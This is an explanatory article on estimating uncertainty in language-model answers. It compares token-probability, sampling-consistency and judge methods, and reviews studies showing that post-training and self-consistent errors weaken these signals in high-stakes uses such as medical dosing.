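# Uncertainty estimation for language models in high-stakes use, and why one method is not enough

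## What an uncertainty score measures and what it can leave out

Uncertainty estimation for language models, also called uncertainty quantification, is the practice of giving a model's answer an uncertainty score. The higher the score, the less the answer should be trusted. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest use, in which the system replies "I do not know" if its confidence in an answer is below a threshold. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) mentions another option for fields such as healthcare, where errors can have serious consequences: the system can pass the question to a human operator.

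Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a feverish child. Doctors set the dose by body weight, usually 10 to 15 milligrams per kilogram. The exchange can go wrong in at least four ways:

- The model never learned the figure and makes one up. This is a knowledge gap, and the system should look the figure up in a trusted source or withhold the answer.
- The parent left out the child's weight. This is input ambiguity. More pharmacology in the training data would not help, and the system has to ask.
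- Several answers are right. For a child of 15 kilograms, 160 and 200 milligrams both fall inside the range, so a model that knows the rule perfectly may give one figure now and the other a minute later. This is output variability, and either figure will do. The danger is a safety check that mistakes the spread for ignorance and throws away a good answer.
- The model learned something false. Perhaps it confuses the daily maximum with a single dose, and gives the same wrong figure every time. This is a self-consistent error. Asking again changes nothing, so the check has to come from outside the model.

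In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" without mentioning age or symptoms. When they had a model rewrite clear medical exam questions to be similarly vague, accuracy dropped across the models they tested. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates output variability with two questions about diabetes. The question of which hormone is missing in type 1 has one answer, insulin, but the question of what a doctor might prescribe for type 2 has several, including metformin, a sulfonylurea or a DPP-4 inhibitor. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that gives a wrong figure for the lowest temperature on record in Antarctica and then, when the user asks, says it is "100% confident".

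In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on the first three kinds, which they chose partly because each calls for a different action. A system can use a single number to decide when to be careful, but not to decide whether to search, ask, answer anyway or call a pharmacist.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary: a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the question $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ that it has already written. A decoding procedure picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model runs again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the steps:

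$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. It divides the model's raw scores $z_i$ before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

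Suppose the next token is the dose, and at temperature $T = 1$ the model gives 160 a probability of 0.60, 200 a probability of 0.30 and 500 a probability of 0.10. At $T = 0.5$ these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At $T = 2$ they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. In ten sampled answers, the dangerous 500 will appear about twice at $T = 2$ and probably not at all at $T = 0.5$. The spread among sampled answers therefore depends partly on the temperature, which the operator sets.

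The model also assigns these probabilities to specific wordings, and one answer can be worded in several ways. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are different strings with the same meaning. A model can therefore spread probability across several phrasings even when they all express the same answer.

Methods for scoring uncertainty fall roughly into three families. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) uses the same division under slightly different names.

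Token-probability methods compute uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote or could have written. Many need only one answer from the model, but companies that sell access to a model often supply only the text, without the probabilities.

Consistency methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how closely the answers agree in meaning. They can work from the model's text output alone, but they require running the model many times.

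In judge methods, a language model assesses an answer that it or another model wrote. Stated confidence is a similar method in which the answering model gives its confidence in words or as a number.

The three families overlap. Semantic entropy, probably the best-known consistency measure, groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, $H = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$, which is zero when all answers mean the same and largest when every group is equally likely. Its original version also uses token probabilities to weight the groups. Other methods fall outside the three families, such as those that read a model's internal states or compare different models.

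The first two families measure spread. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictions, and point out that this quantity has no true value to check it against. They define confidence as the model's belief that its answer is correct, which can be checked. An uncertainty score therefore has to be tested on questions with known answers to establish whether a high score means the answer is probably wrong.

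### Two older words, and why to avoid them here

Statisticians and risk analysts divided uncertainty into two kinds long before language models existed. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data or the question, and more learning can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model, and more learning would reduce it. Shorinwa and colleagues use tomorrow's temperature as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, which is 5 but which GPT-4o mini gave as 6.

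*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty makes sense only inside a chosen model of the situation. For example, the uncertainty in a coin toss looks aleatoric until someone measures the coin's exact physical state, after which any remaining doubt is epistemic.

The standard mathematical version imagines many versions of a model, with different parameters $\theta$, that all fit the training data:

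$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty in each version's predictions, and counts as aleatoric. The second is how much the predictions differ between versions, and counts as epistemic. Training many versions of a large language model is far too expensive, so researchers use substitutes, and the two terms no longer have clear meanings when applied to them.

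Papers disagree about which kind of uncertainty the spread among one model's sampled answers measures. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) calls it aleatoric and derives semantic entropy as exactly the aleatoric term. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) also calls the spread aleatoric, and uses "epistemic" for disagreement with other models. Tomov and colleagues instead treat the spread as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For them, aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the world that depends on how many answers are right and how likely each one is.

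In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) add clarifications to a question and compare the answers. They call the disagreement between clarified versions aleatoric and the remaining entropy epistemic, which swaps the labels in the formula above. They acknowledge that their interpretation of "epistemic" is not the traditional one. Xia and colleagues classify unclear prompts as aleatoric, but *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) lists them among the epistemic sources. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) classifies wrong answers by tone, as epistemic if the reasoning sounds confident and aleatoric if it is hedged.

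Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate even when they are labelled carefully. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, describe a learner left with two possibilities, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means how many remain. Both definitions have serious defenders. They also argue that the distinction breaks down in conversation, because the uncertainty caused by an unclear question is no longer irreducible once the system can ask for clarification. And they cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two quantities, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Estimates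 this closely correlated are of little use for deciding whether to ask the parent or search a database.

The discussion below therefore keeps to the plain names from the dosing example: knowledge gap, input ambiguity, output variability and self-consistent error.

### Grading a score

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and states 99% confidence in each right answer and 95% in each wrong one. The uncertainty score for each answer is 100% minus the stated confidence.

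The most common measure of how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if every wrong answer has an uncertainty score of 5% and every right one has a score of 1%, the AUROC is 1.

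The score is also useful for abstention, which means withholding an answer or passing the question on when uncertainty is too high. If the system abstains whenever confidence is below 97%, it avoids all four errors, but its coverage, the share of questions it still answers, falls to 60%.

Yet the confidences in this example are badly calibrated. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A nurse who reads "95%" expects 19 in 20 such answers to be correct, but here none are. Conversely, a model that states 60% for all ten answers, six of which are correct, is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores don't help in choosing which answers to withhold.

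Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Vashurin and colleagues use held-out questions to fit a curve that turns each raw uncertainty score into an expected answer quality, which can be read as a confidence. The curve falls as uncertainty rises, so it keeps the answers in the same order and, like any correction that does so, cannot fix a bad ranking.

AUROC needs every answer to be simply right or wrong. Translations and summaries are good by degrees, and for these researchers often use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The evaluator withholds answers one after another, the most uncertain first, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under that curve, compared with the areas for a perfect ranking (the "oracle") and a random one, gives the ratio:

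$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, a random one 0, and a ranking worse than random falls below zero. Suppose four answers, from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong, right. If we withhold none, then the most uncertain one, two and three, the share of correct answers among the rest is 0.5, 0.667, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.667. A perfect ranking would average 0.792 and a random one 0.5. The PRR is this ranking's gain over random, 0.167, divided by the perfect ranking's gain, 0.292, or about 0.57. AUROC for the same four answers is 0.75, because the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer.

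These metrics are all averages, and an average can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a test has 100 wrong answers, of which 95 get higher uncertainty scores than every right answer and 5 get lower scores than every right answer. The AUROC is 0.95, a strong result by most papers' standards, but no threshold catches the last five errors unless the system also withholds every right answer. Consistency methods have the same problem with self-consistent errors, which get low uncertainty scores because the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples.

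### The claim to test

The strong claim is that no single method detects every important kind of uncertainty or error, so high-stakes uses need several. The weaker claim is that one method may be enough when the task is narrow and its questions are clear. Both can be true, and most of the practical disagreement is about whether one method is enough for a given use.

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most current methods measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, and so miss wrong answers that a model gives consistently. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that scores based on entropy correlate only moderately with scores from detectors trained to recognise correct answers, and that simple combinations of the two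 can perform better than either alone.

Tomov and colleagues prove a result relevant to both forms. If a question has exactly one right answer and the model spreads its probability over many answers, the right one cannot have received much. High entropy therefore guarantees that the model does not fully know the answer. Low entropy is weaker evidence, since the model may have put most of its probability on a wrong answer, but this cannot happen often for a model with a low average error, which is good support for the weak form.

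The guarantee no longer holds when a question can have several right answers. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between metformin and a sulfonylurea. If both are right and equally likely, the split reflects no gap in the model's knowledge, but if only one is right, it amounts to a random guess. The two probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula applied to them can distinguish the cases.

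This proof applies only to methods that work from the model's distribution over answers. A judge with access to a textbook or a second model trained on other data adds new information, and the proof does not rule out that one such method could handle all four kinds. For those methods, the strong form is an empirical claim, and a single counterexample that held up across tasks would refute it. The weak form depends on how often a particular model is stable and wrong on a particular narrow task, which the proof does not establish. A rough estimate may be enough for trivia, but for children's doses the rate has to be measured.

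## Reading uncertainty from token probabilities

Token-probability methods reuse numbers that the model computes anyway in order to write its answer, so they cost very little. The model's raw scores for the possible next tokens are called logits, and the softmax function (the temperature formula above, with $T = 1$) turns them into probabilities. Entropy then reduces the probabilities at one position to a single number:

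$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and $k$ equally likely tokens give the maximum, $\log k$.

Suppose a model has to pick a child's dose from four options, and its logits for the letters A to D are 5.00, 2.11, 1.60 and 1.19. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The four terms of the entropy are 0.095, 0.150, 0.105 and 0.078, which add up to about 0.43 nats. If all four options were equally likely, the entropy would be about 1.39 nats.

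A simpler score is 1 minus the top probability. It ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options. If option A still has a probability of 0.90 but a single other option has the remaining 0.10, this score stays at 0.10 while the entropy drops to 0.33.

### Scoring answers longer than one token

One position is enough when the answer is a letter. For a sentence, the operator has to combine many positions, and the usual starting point is the probability of the whole sequence. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so researchers work with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. Perplexity (PPL) divides the NLL by the number of tokens $n$ before converting back:

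$$\mathrm{NLL}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{NLL}(y)}{n}\right)$$

The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 1.05 corresponds to an average token probability of about 0.95. Mean token entropy is the average of $H$ over all positions. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on the tokens the model could have written as well as those it wrote.

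Sequence probability falls with every token. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and forty give 0.13, so a threshold on sequence probability will withhold some long answers just for being long. Perplexity averages over tokens and is 1.05 in both cases, but averaging can hide a doubtful token in a long answer. Suppose the model gives the dose a probability of 0.30 and every other token 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.88 in a ten-token answer and 0.96 in a forty-token answer, although the dose is equally doubtful in both. Mean token entropy dilutes a doubtful token in the same way.

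Padding can also make an answer look less certain than it is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested a version of the open model Mistral-7B that answers in full sentences. Many of its filler words could easily have been other words, which lowered the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Only 13 of its wrong answers had a mean of 0.95 or more, compared with 186 for the original model, which answered in about three tokens. At a threshold of 0.80, the wordier version had more wrong answers than the original, 1,473 compared with 1,341.

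Dividing by length does not clearly improve the score in practice. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, compared scores across five open models and three sets of short factual questions. The summed NLL had an average AUROC of 0.715, and the length-averaged version had 0.646. The length-averaged version did better only with Gemma-7B, but on all three sets. Some of the sum's advantage may come from the grading, which used word overlap with a short reference answer and so probably penalised long answers.

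Nguyen and colleagues also tried to estimate the entropy over whole answers. Nobody can list every possible answer, and a plain estimate from ten generated answers had an average AUROC of only 0.600. Their alternative keeps the $K$ most probable answers, with probabilities $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$, and computes a lower bound:

$$H \ge -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

The bound holds because no answer outside the list has a probability above $p_K$, so each contributes at least $-\log p_K$ per unit of probability. If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the entropy is at least 0.95 nats. With $K = 1$, the formula reduces to the NLL of the top answer. As an uncertainty score, the bound averaged 0.739, which is 0.024 better than the NLL alone. To use it, the operator has to generate ten answers and tune a cut-off for each model and dataset on about 100 labelled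 questions.

### Which commercial models still return probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its logits, but several companies that sell access to their models now return less of this information than they used to.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for token probabilities ("logprobs") unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but the two most capable models in the guide, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the company's OpenAI-compatible interface for Claude models ignores the request and always leaves the response field empty. According to the reference page for xAI's *Inference API*, grok-4.20 and newer models also silently ignore the request.

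Google announced logprobs for Gemini as a way to build more reliable applications (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs, and that this is intended. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests which had worked until that day were failing. Operators who rely on logprobs should check that the API still returns them.

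Partial access to token probabilities limits which uncertainty scores a user can compute. Perplexity requires only the probability of each token the model wrote, but entropy also requires the probabilities of the alternatives. Developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could get the probabilities of the written tokens from several GPT-5 models, but some of their requests for two or more alternatives returned errors.

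This loss matters because there is some evidence that token probabilities become more useful as models improve. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave 14 chat models five sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of the chosen letter. Most models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But the more accurate models' probabilities were much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and its AUROC. Falcon 7B, the weakest model, had an AUROC of 0.52, and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest, had 0.86. Those models are now old, and the restrictions above make the test hard to repeat on their successors.

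### How much the subject and the model matter

An average over many topics says little about any one of them. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, broke the results down by subject. They used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 exam-style questions in 14 subjects, most with ten options. Four open models took part: Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B and two sizes of Qwen, with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model replied with the number of an option, and the researchers computed the entropy of that reply. They discarded badly formatted replies, which made up less than 5% of the total. They then measured how well entropy separated wrong answers from right ones. The table gives some of the AUROCs that Sychev and colleagues found:

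| Questions | Qwen 72B | Qwen 1.5B | Phi-4 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Health | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| History | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Law | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| No complex reasoning needed | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Complex reasoning needed | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

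The paper's main claim is that entropy predicts errors on questions that test knowledge but not on those that test reasoning. The supporting figures, 0.73 for biology and 0.55 for mathematics, come from Phi-4. In Qwen 72B, the gap between the two subjects narrows from 0.18 to 0.10, and the mathematics score is well above chance. Entropy predicts that model's errors worst in history, which does not fit the claim well.

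In a more direct test from the same study, a judge labelled each question by whether it needed complex reasoning. The AUROC differed between the two groups by only 0.03 for both Phi-4 and Qwen 72B, and by 0.07 for Mistral, the largest difference. If the labels are roughly right, reasoning explains a small part of the variation.

The choice of model mattered more. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Mistral to 0.77 for Qwen 72B. In physics, chemistry and engineering, Mistral scored 0.44, which means its wrong answers tended to have slightly *lower* entropy than its right ones. Within the Qwen family the larger model did better, but Qwen 1.5B beat both Phi-4 and Mistral, which are many times larger, so size doesn't account for the differences. An operator can't safely rely on an AUROC measured on another model, even for the same subject.

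The mathematics result is also limited to models that had to answer immediately, in one or two tokens, without writing out any working. A model that works through the problem first might have a very different entropy at the final answer, and turning reasoning on can reverse the direction of an uncertainty signal, as the next section explains.

### What the judge in this study was asked

Sychev and colleagues also tested Mistral-Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, as a judge and report an AUROC of 0.49. Their abstract concludes that the judge predicts errors about as well as chance. This result is weaker evidence against judge methods in general than it may first appear.

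The prompts in the appendix describe a different task. The judge must rate the complexity of the question on a scale from high school to postgraduate level, and "must not answer the question". One version requires a number and the other a category. Neither includes the tested model's answer, so the rating could not depend on whether that answer was right.

The result therefore shows only that a question's apparent educational level is a poor guide to whether these models will get it wrong. This matters to anyone planning to send "hard" questions to a human and let the "easy" ones through. The result does not show whether a judge can recognise a wrong answer.

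### Why confident errors escape

A model that gives a drug's maximum daily dose as a single dose may well assign the wrong figure a probability of 0.97, because that probability measures only how likely the figure is to come next in the text. Entropy, sequence probability and perplexity are all computed from the same distribution, so all three will make the wrong answer look reliable.

This problem is worse with names, because once a model has written the first token of a name, the rest tends to follow almost automatically. Huang and colleagues describe one error in which a model claimed that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*. If the first token of a name has a probability of 0.85 and the next three have 0.99 each, the geometric mean is 0.95, even though only the first token settled the answer.

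Post-training makes such errors more common. A base model has learned only to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then on pairs of better and worse answers, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Some also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

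Huang and colleagues compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the post-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes.

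Confident right answers also became more common, so the error rate among answers above the threshold is a fairer measure of the damage. Of the answers at 0.95 or above, 3 to 4% were wrong in the base models and 11 to 26% in the post-trained versions. An operator who chose the threshold on a base model and kept it for the post-trained version would have an error rate several times higher among accepted answers.

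The chat format explains part of the increase. Given the same bare prompts as the base models, three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. Huang and colleagues then followed one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, through the public Tülu 3 training sequence, in which answers stayed at about three tokens throughout:

| Stage | Entropy of first token (nats) | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
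|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.63 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After SFT | 2.82 | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 2.15 | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 1.94 | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

They offer a mathematical explanation for the DPO stage. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, measured relative to the starting model. The training loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Its slope, $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, is negative for every finite gap, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap, whether or not the model knows the fact in question. This plausibly explains why probabilities drift towards the extremes. It doesn't prove that confidence must also rise on unrelated questions. The evidence for that comes from the experiment.

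Capping the gap during training reduced confident errors, mostly when training ran long. After eight passes over the preference data, Mistral-7B made 2,409 confident errors with standard DPO and 1,559 with the cap. After one pass, the figures were 1,630 and 1,591. A customer who only buys access to a finished model can't use this remedy.

The exact multiples in this paper warrant some caution because its tables are inconsistent. Post-trained Mistral-7B makes 1,366 confident errors in one table and 1,630 in another, and post-training lowers the model's accuracy in one table but raises it in another. Confident errors still rise steeply from the base model to the finished assistant in all the tables, so the increase itself seems reliable.

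### Ranking answers above 0.95

Overconfidence need not destroy the ranking, as Plaut and colleagues found. The harder test is whether any ranking survives among answers that all look nearly certain. Huang and colleagues took 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers from each of two post-trained models and compared several scores:

| Score | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
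| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.535 | 0.516 |

"Final-layer entropy" is the same entropy defined at the start of this section, because the final layer produces the ordinary output probabilities. Even when the top token has a probability above 0.95, how the model distributes the remaining probability carries some information. The improvements over the plain geometric mean are small, at 0.025 and 0.009.

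Resampling did little better than guessing because the models repeated most of their confident errors. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral repeated 68% of its confident errors and Qwen repeated 72%.

The comparison may be unfair to resampling. The researchers say that their analysis of the models' layers used confident errors that had already recurred in at least five samples. If this test used the same errors, it left out the ones that resampling can catch. Elsewhere the researchers attribute the same two AUROCs to 1,000 randomly chosen confident errors, so it is unclear how much the selection matters.

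The remaining signal is too weak to be of much use on its own. Of all 5,537 Mistral answers at 0.95 or above, 74.6% were right. Withholding the fifth with the highest entropy raised that to 77.7%, while a perfect ranking would have raised it to 93%. For Qwen, the same step raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. On a third model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an entropy threshold set to keep 97% of the confident right answers removed 16 of 324 confident errors.

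## Measuring agreement among repeated answers

Consistency methods need only the text of a model's answers, so they still work with the commercial models that no longer return token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute semantic entropy in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times. Their main tests used ten samples at temperature 1.
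2. A grouping model compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. The comparison takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to "What is the capital of France?"
3. Each group $c$ receives a probability $p(c)$, and the score is the entropy of these probabilities.

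The standard version computes $p(c)$ from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group instead, and it performed about as well.

Suppose a model answers the dosing question for a 15-kilogram child ten times. Five answers mean 160 milligrams, three mean 200 and two mean 500. The groups have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03 nats. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant 160 milligrams, and also if all ten meant 500.

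A simpler score is the agreement rate, the share of samples in the largest group, which is 0.5 in this example. It ignores how the other samples divide. If the five remaining answers were all different from each other, the agreement rate would still be 0.5, but the entropy would rise to 1.50. The agreement rate suits majority voting, in which the system returns the most common answer.

### Settings and their costs

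Each extra sample requires generating another full answer, but a small set can miss rare answers. If a model gives a certain answer 10% of the time, that answer will be missing from 59% of sets of five samples and 35% of sets of ten. Entropy estimates from small sets therefore tend to be too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirmed this by comparing small sets with sets of 100.

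*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of samples, to make scores from different sample sizes comparable. This fixes the maximum at 1, but the same split can still get different scores at different sample sizes. If 80% of the answers fall into one group and 20% into another, the entropy is 0.50 nats for both five and ten samples, but the divided score is 0.31 for five and 0.22 for ten. An operator who changes the number of samples should choose the threshold again.

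Temperature involves a similar trade-off. At zero, the model repeats one answer, so the entropy is always zero. If the temperature is too high, answers vary even on questions the model can answer reliably. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) advises tuning the temperature for this reason.

However, tuning the temperature does little to help detect the confident errors that Huang and colleagues resampled. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the rate at which Mistral-7B repeated these errors from 94% to 44%, but increased the AUROC of agreement among the samples only from 0.51 to 0.55. At 1.0, only 12% of samples contained the right answer, so most of the new answers were also wrong.

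The third choice is which model groups the answers. DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment, needs little compute. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters. Their algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, checking entailment in both directions. Ten answers with the same meaning therefore need 18 checks, and ten with different meanings need 90.

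Grouping can go wrong by separating answers that agree or by merging answers that differ. In one example, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The grouping model separated the two, which raised the entropy and made a good answer look unreliable. The opposite mistake would be worse. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. A grouping model that overlooked the last letter would put both answers in one group and hide the error.

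Checking long answers takes far more computation, because each contains many claims. Farquhar and colleagues checked GPT-4's biographies of 21 people by having a model split the texts into 150 claims and write six questions about each claim. GPT-4 then answered every question three times, which made 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 per biography. The resulting scores separated the 45 false claims from the true ones better than two judge methods did, although one of the judge methods gave slightly better accuracy once the system withheld more than a fifth of the claims.

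### The original results

Three of the *Nature* paper's four authors had proposed semantic entropy in 2023. The paper tested it much more widely, on six open chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real web searches and school mathematics. The researchers removed the reference passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few errors when given them.

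Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over the exact wordings scored 0.691, so the grouping step added 0.099. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier that the researchers trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They set aside three other kinds of error: common misconceptions learned from the training data, false statements made in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. Farquhar said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

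The tests still counted every wrong answer, so the figure of 0.790 includes whatever consistent errors the models made. The paper argues that confabulations must have been a main category of error, because the trained classifier could in principle spot other kinds and still did worse. This is fairly weak evidence, because the classifier learned from only 400 examples per question set and may have been a poor detector. Finding out how many errors are consistent requires counting them directly.

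### Errors that do not vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors. When the model's greedy answer to a question was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They labelled the error self-consistent only if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer.

They then built two test sets for each model. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only errors that varied, in equal numbers and alongside equal numbers of right answers. The table averages their AUROCs over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia):

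| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probes on two models | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict errors from a model's internal states. The researchers trained the probes in the table on one question set and tested them on the other.

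The drop to 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. The model repeated each of these errors 15 times out of 15, so ten samples at the same temperature will rarely differ, and the entropy will be at or near zero. No right answer can score below zero, so if every self-consistent error scored exactly zero, the AUROC could not exceed 0.5, however good the method was on other errors. The other rows are more informative. Every method got worse, but the ones that use something besides agreement kept some ability to find these errors.

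Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is resampled. Tan and colleagues counted these errors, and errors that varied between samples, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, the varying errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors in total, but resampling misses a larger share of them.

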